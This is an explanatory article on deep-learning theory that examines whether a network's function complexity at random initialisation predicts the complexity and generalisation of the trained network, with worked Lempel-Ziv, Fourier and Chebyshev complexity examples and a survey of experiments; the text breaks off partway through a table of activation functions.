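# Does a neural network's complexity at random initialisation predict the simplicity of what it learns?

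## What is claimed about networks before and after training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. The weights are random before training, but for most common designs the untrained function is still usually smooth and regular. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argued that this regularity comes from the network's design, that researchers can measure it before training, and that it also shapes what the network computes afterwards. Their account competes with the more common view that the training procedure itself steers networks towards simple functions.

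### A network as a function of inputs and weights

The plainest design is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which consists of simple units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers $s_j$ coming out of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight $W_j$, adds them up together with one further number $b$ (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function $\phi$, the activation function:

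$$z = b + \sum_j W_j s_j, \qquad \text{output} = \phi(z).$$

The result goes to every neuron in the next layer, and the totals in the last layer are the network's output. A small example in the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) has four inputs, three intermediate layers of five neurons and one output, which makes 91 weights and biases. Networks in real use have millions or billions of them.

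A network is usually written $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of all its weights and biases. Fixing $\theta$ gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and a different $\theta$ gives a different rule. Changing $\theta$ does not change the architecture, which consists of the number and size of the layers, the pattern of connections, and the activation function.

The three activation functions that matter most here are ReLU, tanh and sine. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, and sine oscillates. Doubling the input to a ReLU either doubles its output or leaves it at zero, so the shape of the response doesn't change. With larger inputs, tanh reaches its flat parts and sine goes through more oscillations, so the size of the weights affects the functions that tanh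 and sine networks compute much more than those that ReLU networks compute.

Engineers start from random weights because, if every weight began at zero, all the neurons in a layer would perform the same computation and the layer would behave as though it had one neuron. They usually draw each weight independently from a bell curve or a uniform distribution centred on zero. The typical size of the draws is called the initialisation scale, often written $\sigma_w$.

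Gradient descent then trains the network using a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples. In *Batch Matrix-form Equations and Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025), each training step computes the outputs, calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly, with a learning rate that controls the size of the adjustment. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common variant, uses only a small batch of examples in each step.

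A trained network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. People care instead about the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source, which they estimate by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. A network that does well on new examples is said to generalise. A network that gets every training example right is said to interpolate, and it may or may not generalise.

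### Many functions fit the same examples

Many different functions can fit the same training examples. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in $2^7 = 128$ ways, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, nearly all of which the network can express. If the training set gives the right answer for 64 of the combinations, $2^{64}$ functions, about 18 billion billion, agree with every example. Together these functions give every possible set of answers for the other 64 combinations, so one picked at random would get half of those answers right on average.

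Real networks have the same freedom. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an MLP with 1.7 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 52% on the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same architecture again. It still reached 100% on the training images, but only about 10% on the test images, the level of guessing. They also tested a network better suited to images, and its test accuracy fell from 86% to 10% when the labels were randomised. None of these runs used standard methods to prevent overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. So these architectures can represent functions that memorise the training examples and are useless on other images, yet with true labels gradient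 descent finds functions that generalise better.

A method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions about the target function (the true input-output rule) that are built into its architecture, optimiser, loss and so on. It includes whatever breaks the tie between functions that fit the data equally well. An inductive bias can exclude some functions, as when a statistician fits a straight line and so rules out every curve, or it can leave all functions available and favour some. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. The fit is a line when the data lie on one, even though many curves pass through the same points, but it can still bend when the data do.

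Wilson thinks that soft preferences of this kind explain most of the mystery, and that decades-old theory covers them. One of the bounds Wilson relies on limits the error on fresh examples to the training error plus a term that shrinks as the prior weight of the chosen function increases. The prior can be any weighting of functions fixed before seeing the data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that classical theory connects generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of functions, and that they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of a single function. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Wilson's bound holds for any prior. Its guarantee is best when the prior favours functions that suit the task, which are simple functions only if the task is simple. Explaining generalisation therefore requires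 an account of which functions networks favour and a separate reason to think that real tasks resemble those functions.

### From random weights to a prior over functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the preference in what they named the parameter-function map, the rule that takes each setting of the weights $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes $\theta$ and leaves the function untouched. Some functions have far more settings behind them than others, and so turn up far more often when the weights are random. The probability of each function under a random draw,

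$$P(f) = \Pr\big[\theta \sim p_{\text{prior}} : f_\theta = f\big],$$

is the prior over functions. An even spread over weights does not imply an even spread over functions. Teney and colleagues compare the choice of parametrisation to the choice between coordinate systems in geometry. Points with a uniformly random angle and a uniformly random distance from the origin crowd towards the centre of a disc, while points with uniformly random horizontal and vertical positions do not crowd anywhere. This is the sense of their paper's subtitle, "Random Networks are not Random Functions".

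To extend this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues have to assume that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error roughly evenly, an assumption they call informal. If it does, training will also usually produce functions that take up a large share of the weight space. They were asking why networks generalise at all, and the prior over functions may have little to do with the separate question of why one optimiser beats another by a few percentage points.

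### The three propositions

Teney and colleagues' claim is only about complexity, so it is coarser and easier to test than a claim about the whole prior. In the formal version in their appendix, $F$ is the target function, $\bar f$ is a network with random weights, $f^*$ is a network of the same architecture after training, and $C(\cdot)$ is a number that measures a function's complexity, for instance by how much high-frequency variation the function contains.

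**Random-weight networks have a characteristic complexity.** For every architecture and every distribution of random weights there is a number $c$, the preferred complexity, such that

$$C(\bar f) = c \quad \text{with very high probability.}$$

A continuous measure cannot be expected to give exactly equal values, so the sensible reading is that they cluster tightly. The distribution has to be "uninformed", meaning that nobody has tuned it to a task, and the standard choice is a uniform range. The formula does not require $c$ to be low.

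**The characteristic complexity carries over to trained networks.** After training,

$$C(f^*) = g(c),$$

where $g$ is an increasing function that nobody knows. The appendix has only "monotonic", which would also allow $g$ to fall. But it goes on to explain that the choice of architecture shifts the learned function's complexity "up or down similarly" to the untrained one's, and that makes sense only if $g$ rises.

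**A match with the task improves generalisation.** Take two architectures with preferred complexities $c_1$ and $c_2$. If

$$|C(F) - g(c_1)| < |C(F) - g(c_2)|,$$

then the first architecture generalises better after training. On this view ReLU networks are popular because their preferred complexity is low and so are the targets in many practical tasks. Some of the same researchers later qualified the point: Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, found the bias of ReLU networks close to ideal for classifying images and inadequate for several other tasks.

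The name "redshift" comes from physics, where it means a shift of observed light towards lower frequencies. Similarly, the weight space of common networks over-represents low-frequency functions. The name fits only those networks, because an architecture with a high preferred complexity would produce a shift towards higher frequencies.

The formal statement needs three conditions before it can be tested. The architectures being compared must share a single $g$, because if each had its own, $g$ could be chosen to make any result satisfy $C(f^*) = g(c)$. They must also share a task, since a network that fits intricate data must learn a more intricate function than one that fits a straight line. Finally, $g$ must be strictly increasing, because a flat $g$ would mean that training had removed the difference in complexity between architectures.

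The condition for good generalisation is too strong as stated. It implies that, of any two architectures, the one closer to the target in complexity will generalise better, but two functions can have the same complexity and disagree on every input. Teney and colleagues concede in their main text that matching is "beneficial for generalization but hardly sufficient", so they defend at most a tendency. Finding that good networks match their targets' complexity after training would be no discovery, because a network that has learned the target perfectly has the target's complexity by definition. The claim becomes interesting when complexity is measured before training.

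### What "predict" can mean here

Since $g$ is unknown, the preferred complexities of different architectures predict only the order of their trained networks' complexities. If three architectures have preferred complexities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, trained complexities of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 would agree with the claim, and so would 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. It would count against the claim if the 0.6 architecture ended up with a lower trained complexity than the 0.2 one on the same task.

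The order is less useful for predicting generalisation. If two trained networks are both simpler than the target, the one whose architecture has the higher preferred complexity is closer to the target and should generalise better. If both are more complex than the target, the other should generalise better. If the target lies between them, researchers would need to know $g$ to tell which should generalise better. They can still test whether accuracy on test data rises to a peak and then falls as they increase the preferred complexity, and whether the peak comes at a higher preferred complexity when the target is more complex. Teney and colleagues designed their tests around this pattern.

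It also matters what is being compared, and the word "predict" covers at least three cases:

- **Between architectures.** Random ReLU networks compute simpler functions than random sine networks of the same depth. Does the order survive training?
- **Between initialisation scales.** Two copies of one tanh architecture start with small and with large weights, and the second computes a more complex function at the start. Is it still the more complex one at the end?
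- **Between random seeds.** Two networks share an architecture and a scale and differ only in the luck of the draw (the seed is the number that fixes a computer's random choices). Does the one with the slightly more complex start finish with the more complex function?

Neural redshift is a claim about architectures and weight scales. The preferred complexity $c$ is defined for an architecture together with a distribution of weights, and tanh and sine networks have no preferred complexity until the scale is specified. The claim does not cover differences between seeds. If nearly all draws from one distribution have the same complexity, there is little difference between them for training to preserve, so a lack of correlation across seeds between complexity before and after training would not be evidence against the claim.

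Some experiments use a prefactor, a constant that multiplies the input of every activation function. This case falls between the first two. In an untrained network, a prefactor has an effect similar to that of larger weights and biases. But gradient descent changes the weights and not the prefactor, so the prefactor acts as a lasting part of the architecture.

Even a perfect correlation between complexity before and after training would not show what causes it. Teney and colleagues think that the untrained and trained functions resemble each other because the same architecture produced both. Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, argue that the initial function itself causes the outcome, because its high frequencies can survive training and harm generalisation. Xu (2018), in *Understanding training and generalization in deep learning by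 Fourier analysis*, attributes simplicity to the training dynamics, because gradient descent prioritises the low-frequency parts of the target, a tendency now known as spectral bias. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, argue that many ordinary training recipes erase the influence of the initialisation scale.

These views can be partly true together, and Teney and colleagues say that their results do not invalidate earlier work on the biases of gradient descent. But the views lead to different expectations in particular cases. If a ReLU network starts with a complicated function and is then trained on simple data, Ramasinghe and colleagues expect the complications to persist, while Teney and colleagues expect them to fade. If Das and colleagues are right about a given training recipe, $g$ is flat with respect to the initialisation scale, so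 the scale cannot be used to predict anything about the trained network, even if the choice between ReLU and sine still can.

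## How is the complexity of a network's function measured?

All three propositions of neural redshift compare values of $C$, so testing them requires a rule that assigns a number to each function. Researchers use several such rules, most of which involve running the network on a fixed set of inputs and scoring how irregular the outputs are. Because the score depends only on inputs and outputs, the same rule works for an untrained network, a trained one and the target function.

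### From a network to a list of outputs

Teney and colleagues run a network with two inputs on a 64 × 64 grid of evenly spaced input values between −1 and 1, which gives a square table of 4,096 outputs. If the table is drawn as an image, with the lowest output black and the highest white, a simple function looks like a soft gradient and a very complex one looks like television static. Some complexity measures use the table directly. Others need a sequence, which Teney and colleagues produce by reading the table column by column.

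A network with yes-or-no inputs has a finite number of possible input combinations, so it doesn't need a grid. For the seven-input network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, listing the output for each combination in numerical order (0000000, 0000001, 0000010 and so on) gives a 128-bit string that completely specifies the function.

Grids quickly become too large as the number of inputs grows. With 64 values per input, three inputs require 262,144 points, and a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, which has 784 inputs, would require $64^{784}$. For networks with that many inputs, researchers sample points along lines through the input space.

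### Kolmogorov complexity and why it needs a substitute

The most general measure of a string's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but almost certainly none can output the results of a million coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other. That constant is negligible for long strings, but it can easily exceed the complexity of a 16-bit string.

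No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is at most that program's length, but no general method can rule out a shorter one. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't work, because some never stop running and no general test can identify which ones. In practice, researchers use compression algorithms, which look for a limited range of regularities.

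### The Lempel-Ziv score, worked by hand

Valle Pérez and colleagues use an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It cuts a string into phrases from left to right. Each phrase starts where the previous one ended and is the shortest stretch that has not occurred before. Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013) state the rule exactly in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size*. A phrase that ends at position $h$ must not appear anywhere in the first $h-1$ symbols, although the phrase without its last symbol may have occurred earlier. The earlier copy can overlap the phrase itself. The final phrase may be a repeat, because the string can end before the phrase becomes new.

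Writing $N_w$ for the number of phrases, the score of a string $x$ of $n$ bits is

$$K_{LZ}(x)=\begin{cases}\log_2 n & \text{if } x \text{ is all 0s or all 1s}\\[4pt] \log_2 n\cdot\dfrac{N_w(x_1\ldots x_n)+N_w(x_n\ldots x_1)}{2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The factor $\log_2 n$ is roughly the number of bits a program needs to point to a position in the string when it copies earlier material. Averaging the forward and backward counts makes the scale finer. A constant string would have two phrases under the ordinary rule, but the special case scores it as one phrase.

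Take four yes-or-no inputs, so that a function is a string of 16 bits and $\log_2 n = 4$. The function "output the first input bit" gives 0000000011111111. The first phrase is 0. The next begins at position 2 and continues through the zeros, since each longer run of zeros also occurs one place earlier, until the first 1 makes it new: 00000001. The remaining seven 1s repeat the run that starts one place earlier, so they form the final phrase. The parse is

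$$0\;.\;00000001\;.\;1111111$$

with three phrases. The reversed string is the same with 0 and 1 swapped, so it also has three, and the score is 4 × 3 = 12.

The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. With four inputs, its 16 outputs form the string 0110100110010110, which the algorithm cuts as follows.

| Positions | Phrase | Why it ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | first symbol |
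| 2 | 1 | no 1 has occurred yet |
| 3–4 | 10 | 1 has occurred, 10 has not |
| 5–7 | 100 | 10 has occurred, 100 has not |
| 8–11 | 1100 | 110 has occurred, 1100 has not |
| 12–15 | 1011 | 101 has occurred, 1011 has not |
| 16 | 0 | the string ends |

That makes seven phrases. The string reads the same in both directions, so the score is 4 × 7 = 28. A 16-bit string can have at most eight phrases, as 0100110001111010 does when read forwards (0.1.00.11.000.111.101.0). Parity is therefore near the top of the scale, even though its rule takes one short sentence to state. The second half of the parity string is the first half with 0 and 1 swapped, but the algorithm counts only exact repeats.

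The problem is less severe for longer strings. Parity on seven inputs gives 128 bits, which split into 13 phrases in each direction. A common benchmark for random strings of that length is $n/\log_2 n$, or about 18 phrases. Estevez-Rams and colleagues found that short random strings tend to lie above this benchmark. So the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) score reflects part of parity's structure once the string is long enough to contain long repeats.

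Other simple rules get high scores at any practical length. Estevez-Rams and colleagues describe a short procedure that builds strings with more phrases than typical random strings of the same length. They found that the binary digits of π, √2 and the golden ratio had the same LZ complexity as random digits, although short programs generate all three. A high LZ score is therefore weak evidence that a function is complex, although a low score is good evidence that it is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their networks did well on some non-random functions with the maximum LZ score. They take this to suggest that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of simplicity than LZ does.

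The score is also not a length in bits, since parity scores 28 and its string is only 16 bits long. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) allows for LZ scores up to 1.3 times the length of the string. The theorems that relate LZ complexity to information content hold for infinitely long strings, and convergence to that limit is extremely slow. Estevez-Rams and colleagues calculate that one correction term in the upper bound falls to 0.1 only at about $4 \times 10^{50}$ bits.

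### The order of the inputs and the rounding of outputs

A function's score depends on the order in which its inputs are listed, even though that order is not part of the function. "Output the second input bit" is the same rule as "output the first input bit" with the inputs relabelled, but its string, 0000111100001111, has four phrases (0.0001.1110.0001111) and scores 16 instead of 12. Input order affects parity's score much more. If the inputs are listed in a Gray code, where each differs from the one before in a single bit, parity becomes 0101010101010101, with three phrases and a score of 12.

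Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the measured complexity depends on how the inputs are ordered, but say the effect is negligible for simple orderings. A Gray code is a simple ordering, so the effect can't be negligible for every function. Their claim is more plausible for smooth functions on a grid, where any reasonable path through the table passes long runs of similar values. Teney and colleagues tried snake, zig-zag and spiral paths and found very little difference.

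Grid outputs are real numbers that hardly ever repeat exactly, so Teney and colleagues divide the range between a function's lowest and highest output into ten levels and round each output to a level. They then count the entries in the dictionary that the compression algorithm builds. Ripples much smaller than a tenth of the range mostly disappear. But because the levels span each function's own range, the tiny ripples of an almost constant function are stretched to fill all ten. Teney and colleagues say that using many more levels makes virtually no difference if there are enough outputs, but more levels would not prevent this stretching.

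### Counting waves and polynomials

Fourier analysis rewrites the table of outputs as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector $k=(k_1,k_2)$, which counts its cycles across the grid in each direction, and a coefficient

$$\tilde f(k)=\sum_{x\in \text{grid}} e^{-2\pi i\, x\cdot k/64}\, f(x),$$

where $x$ stands for the position of a point in the grid. The size $|\tilde f(k)|$ is the strength of the wave. Fourier complexity is the average frequency, weighted by strength:

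$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f)=\frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\lVert k\rVert}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|}.$$

With 64 points in each direction, the grid can register at most 32 cycles. Faster oscillations show up as slower ones, so the measure can understate the complexity of very rough functions. Pure noise contains all frequencies about equally and scores about 24.

Teney and colleagues give two versions of the sum. The one in their main text starts at frequency 1, while the one in their appendix also includes frequency 0, which is the function's average value. In the appendix version, adding a constant to every output lowers the score without changing the function's shape. The main-text version gives a small oscillation around a constant value the same score as a large one.

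A single average also hides how the frequencies are distributed. A function with half its strength at 2 cycles and half at 30 scores 16, as does a function with all its strength at 16 cycles. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that every random network they examined had a single peak in its spectrum. This defence is reasonable for random networks but weaker for trained ones, which they score the same way, because a network trained on a photograph may well combine a smooth background with fine detail.

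Chebyshev complexity replaces the waves with polynomials $T_n$ of increasing order, where $T_0(x)=1$, $T_1(x)=x$ and $T_{n+1}(x)=2xT_n(x)-T_{n-1}(x)$. For two inputs, each term of the sum is a product $T_{n_1}(x_1)\,T_{n_2}(x_2)$ with a coefficient $c_{n_1n_2}$, and

$$C_{\text{Chebyshev}}(f)=\frac{\sum_{n_1,n_2}|c_{n_1n_2}|\,\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}}{\sum_{n_1,n_2}|c_{n_1n_2}|}.$$

Teney and colleagues use orders up to 100 and leave out three grid points at each edge to keep the calculation stable. They also tried Legendre polynomials, a related family, which were less stable.

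The two measures can rank very simple functions in opposite orders. With one input, the straight line $f(x)=x$ is $T_1$, so its Chebyshev complexity is 1, while that of one full sine wave is about 2.3. The sine wave's Fourier complexity is 1, but the line's is several times higher. Fourier analysis treats the grid as repeating, so the line jumps from its highest value to its lowest at each edge, and reproducing that jump takes waves of every frequency.

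### Comparing neighbouring inputs

For functions of yes-or-no inputs, a different approach is to ask how often a small change to the input changes the output. The critical sample ratio, in Valle Pérez and colleagues' version, is the share of inputs that have at least one neighbour with a different output, where a neighbour differs in exactly one bit:

$$\text{CSR}(f)=\frac{\#\{x : f(y)\neq f(x)\text{ for some neighbour } y \text{ of } x\}}{2^n}.$$

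For continuous inputs such as images, the usual definition counts sampled inputs that have a differently classified point within some fixed distance.

One such neighbour is enough to make an input critical. Every input has one under both parity and the function that outputs the first bit, so both functions get the maximum score of 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues also use a measure that includes the share of all single-bit flips that change the output, which differs between the two functions. Entropy, another of their measures, depends only on the balance of 0s and 1s in the string. The table gives the scores of five functions of four bits.

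| Function | Output string | LZ score | Entropy | Critical sample ratio | Share of flips that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0000000000000000 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only if all bits are 1 | 0000000000000001 | 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.125 |
| First bit | 0000000011111111 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second bit | 0000111100001111 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Parity | 0110100110010110 | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

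The Fourier–Walsh expansion is a form of Fourier analysis for yes-or-no functions, and it writes a function as a weighted sum of products of its inputs. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) counts a function as simple if most of the weight in this expansion lies on products of few inputs. If the two possible values of each bit are 1 and −1, the first-bit function is $x_1$ and parity is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Parity is a useful test case because it has a short description, but its single term has the highest possible degree, which makes it as complex as possible in terms of frequency. Anyone who claims that networks favour "simple" functions therefore has to specify which sense they mean.

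### Sampling lines in high dimensions

When the grid is too large, the measures use only a selection of inputs, and the score depends on which ones are selected. In experiments on digit images, Teney and colleagues chose random corners of the input space, sampled points along the straight lines between them, and computed the LZ score from the differences between successive outputs. At a corner, every pixel has its lowest or highest value, so the image is a random pattern of black and white pixels. A network may behave differently on such patterns than on digits.

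In their 2025 paper, Teney and colleagues drew the lines between training examples instead. They also replaced the LZ score with total variation, the total amount by which the output rises and falls along a line. For points $x_1,\dots,x_{100}$ on a line,

$$TV(f)=\text{average over lines of }\sum_{i=1}^{99}|f(x_{i+1})-f(x_i)|.$$

They averaged the score over 200 lines, each joining two examples with different labels. Before adding up the changes along a line, they subtracted the straight path between the outputs at the line's two ends, so a linear function scores 0. A steady climb from 0 to 1 and a sudden jump from 0 to 1 both have a total variation of 1, but after the subtraction the climb scores 0 and a jump halfway along scores about 2.

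Total variation closely followed a Fourier-based measure across many tanh networks trained on one tabular dataset, with prefactors from 0.1 to 8, and Teney and colleagues report similar results elsewhere. They prefer total variation because it is easier to compute reliably. However, doubling every output doubles the total variation but leaves Fourier complexity unchanged, so a classifier that merely becomes more confident during training can appear to become more complex. Total variation also can't be compared between datasets, because the distances between examples differ.

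Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, combine lines between data points with Chebyshev polynomials. For two examples $x_1$ and $x_2$, they fit a polynomial to the network's output along the line that joins them:

$$f(\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2)\approx\sum_{k=0}^{K}c_k\,T_k(2\alpha-1),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The effective degree is $\sum_k |c_k|\,k$, averaged over many lines. A normalised version divides by $\sum_k|c_k|$, which removes the dependence on the size of the outputs. When the network has many outputs, these are first reduced to the few directions in which they vary most.

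Measuring along lines could miss complexity that appears only when several inputs vary together. Zhang and colleagues prove that this almost never happens for polynomials. If one polynomial has a higher degree than another, its average degree along enough random lines is higher too. The proof assumes that the data spread out in every direction of the input space, which is doubtful for images. It also applies to the exact degree, not the effective degree that they measure.

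They then trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of training settings. Effective degree correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test accuracy than weight size or sharpness (how quickly the loss rises when the weights change) did. For each measure, they reported the variant with the best correlation, which somewhat inflates all the correlations. They measured complexity after training, so the results support effective degree as a measure of complexity but do not test whether complexity before training predicts anything.

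### Agreement between the measures

Teney and colleagues found that the Fourier, Legendre, Chebyshev and LZ scores of random-weight networks correlate closely. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise found that the measures they used correlate on functions sampled from their seven-input network, though the measures differ in the regularities they detect. A large difference between architectures is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one formula.

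Agreement between the measures doesn't show that they are interchangeable. Random networks range from nearly flat functions to something like noise, and any sensible measure of roughness will put those two extremes in the same order. Measures can agree over that whole range and still rank two similar ReLU networks differently. The Fourier and polynomial formulas are also nearly the same, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement of either with LZ. None of the measures captures the distinctive patterns that different activation functions produce in Teney and colleagues' pictures.

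The correlation between two measures also depends on which functions are sampled. Complex strings exponentially outnumber simple ones, so a random sample contains almost no simple strings. Two measures can therefore agree on nearly the whole sample but disagree about simple strings. To address this, Erturk and colleagues sampled strings evenly across levels of complexity. They found differences between five measures at low and intermediate complexity that ordinary sampling would miss. Common networks mostly compute functions in that range.

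Teney and colleagues rescale each measure so that the values they observed run from 0 to 1. This preserves the order of the networks and the correlations between measures, but a score of 0 means the simplest function observed rather than a constant function, and a function that scores 0.4 is not twice as complex as one that scores 0.2. Adding one very complex architecture to the comparison would lower nearly all the other scores. To tell whether an architecture matches a target function, we have to score both with the same measure, inputs and rescaling.

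## How complex are the functions of random-weight networks?

To see directly which functions an architecture favours, researchers can draw its weights at random many times and examine the resulting functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this thoroughly for one small network, and Teney and colleagues later did it for a wide range of architectures.

### Ten billion draws from one small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven inputs and two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 40 ReLU neurons each, with 2,001 weights and biases in total. They drew every weight and bias from a bell curve or a uniform distribution and recorded which of the $2^{128}$ possible functions the network computed. They repeated this ten million times for most distributions and $10^{10}$ times for one. The share of draws that produce a function estimates its probability $P(f)$.

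If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly not contain the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent and found that the probabilities follow a Zipf law,

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln N},\qquad N=2^{128},$$

where $r$ is the rank. The second function is half as likely as the first, and the hundredth is a hundredth as likely. The formula has no constants to adjust, since $N$ is just the number of possible functions. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the curve.

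If the law holds down to the last rank, the most common function is $2^{128}$ times as likely as the rarest, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can cover only about ten of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation. The fit is also rough at the highest ranks. The law gives the most common function a probability of 1.1%, but when Yang and Salman (2019) repeated the experiment in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, with 10,000 draws and inputs coded as −1 and 1, a single function came up in more than 10% of the draws.

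Valle Pérez and colleagues compared each function's probability with its LZ complexity in a sample of $10^8$ draws. They left out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance can greatly overstate a rare function's probability. All the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity. Probability was also related to the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and to two measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, so the result isn't specific to LZ complexity.

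### Common functions and typical functions

Random networks often compute complex functions, because there are so many of these functions, even though each one is extremely unlikely. Under the Zipf law, every tenfold range of ranks, such as 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000, has about the same total probability, 2.6%. The ten billion most common functions therefore account for only about a quarter of all draws.

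Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this balance in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using the same seven inputs and networks with ten layers of 40 neurons. They calculated how often $10^8$ random draws of the weights produced each level of LZ complexity. For tanh networks with $\sigma_w=1$, whose prior over functions resembles that of ReLU networks, the distribution was nearly flat, so high and low scores were about equally common. When they picked functions uniformly instead, nearly all had high scores. Drawing random weights therefore makes simple functions far more common than picking functions uniformly does, but the scores still vary widely from draw to draw.

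The seven-input experiments are strong evidence of a simplicity bias, but their nearly flat distribution of complexity counts against the first proposition of neural redshift. That proposition requires the complexity of random networks to cluster around one value $c$.

Some of the simplicity also comes from a lack of variation. Yang and Salman calculated that, in infinitely wide ReLU networks with the same two hidden layers, constant functions account for more than 80% of the variance of the output. A typical network of this kind is almost constant, and rounding its output to yes or no makes it more so. Strings with very few 1s get low LZ scores, so a network that gives nearly every input the same answer can count as simple, but in a rather uninteresting way.

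### Random labels for a thousand photographs

Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, a design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole image. They drew random weights for a four-layer network 250 times and recorded the yes-or-no label that each resulting network gave to each of 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

The photographs can be labelled in $2^{1000}$ ways, too many to estimate each labelling's probability by counting how often random networks produce it. The probabilities were instead estimated from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become wider. Complexity was measured by the critical sample ratio, the share of photographs with a differently classified point nearby. More probable labellings tended to have lower ratios, and the correlation was strong.

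The evidence is thinner than in the seven-input case, since it consists of 250 draws from one architecture and the probabilities are approximate. The approximation could be checked on ten images of handwritten digits, where the Gaussian process agreed closely with the frequencies from ten million draws of a fully connected network. For 10,000 training images, the approximate probability of the labels fell by many orders of magnitude as more of the correct labels were replaced with random ones. So the bias probably extends to functions of real images, at least for ReLU networks, the only kind tested.

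### Replacing ReLU with an S-shaped activation

Yang and Salman asked whether the bias holds for every architecture. They reran the seven-input experiment with erf, an S-shaped activation function that closely resembles tanh. As they increased the initialisation scale $\sigma_w$, fewer draws gave the same function, and at $\sigma_w=2$ all 10,000 gave different functions.

A lack of repeats doesn't prove that the functions are complex. With smaller weights, the erf networks mostly computed nearly linear functions, which are simple but numerous enough that few draws coincide. Yang and Salman provide better evidence of complexity with a calculation for an infinitely wide erf network with 32 layers, no biases and $\sigma_w=2$. Such a network can compute only odd functions, meaning those whose output flips when all the inputs flip. They found that every odd function is equally likely, so the network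 has no simplicity bias apart from that restriction.

Mingard and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in their ten-layer tanh networks. The bias weakened steadily as they raised $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8, while that of ReLU networks hardly changed. At $\sigma_w=8$ they estimate that the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$, so even the simplest functions have a probability of only about $3\times10^{-14}$ each, and most draws are complex because there are far more complex functions than simple ones.

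A network can therefore be vastly more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, and still nearly always compute a complex one. Preferred complexity describes a typical draw, so these networks have a high preferred complexity despite their simplicity bias.

### The survey of components

Teney and colleagues moved from yes-or-no inputs to continuous ones. Most of their survey uses MLPs with two inputs, one output and between one and six layers, which they scored on the 64 × 64 grid with the Fourier, polynomial and LZ measures. They drew biases uniformly between −1 and 1, and weights uniformly between $-s$ and $s$, where

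$$s=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}}.$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of neurons on the two sides of the connection. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives a standard initialisation, and a larger $\alpha$ enlarges the weights by that factor. When the two layers have equal width, $\alpha$ equals $\sigma_w$ in the usual convention, where a weight has standard deviation $\sigma_w/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$.

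| Activation function | Formula | Largest $\alpha$ tested | Effect of more layers and larger weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | 10 | Practically none |
| GELU, Swish, SELU | variants of ReLU with a curved section | 10 | Slightly more complex |
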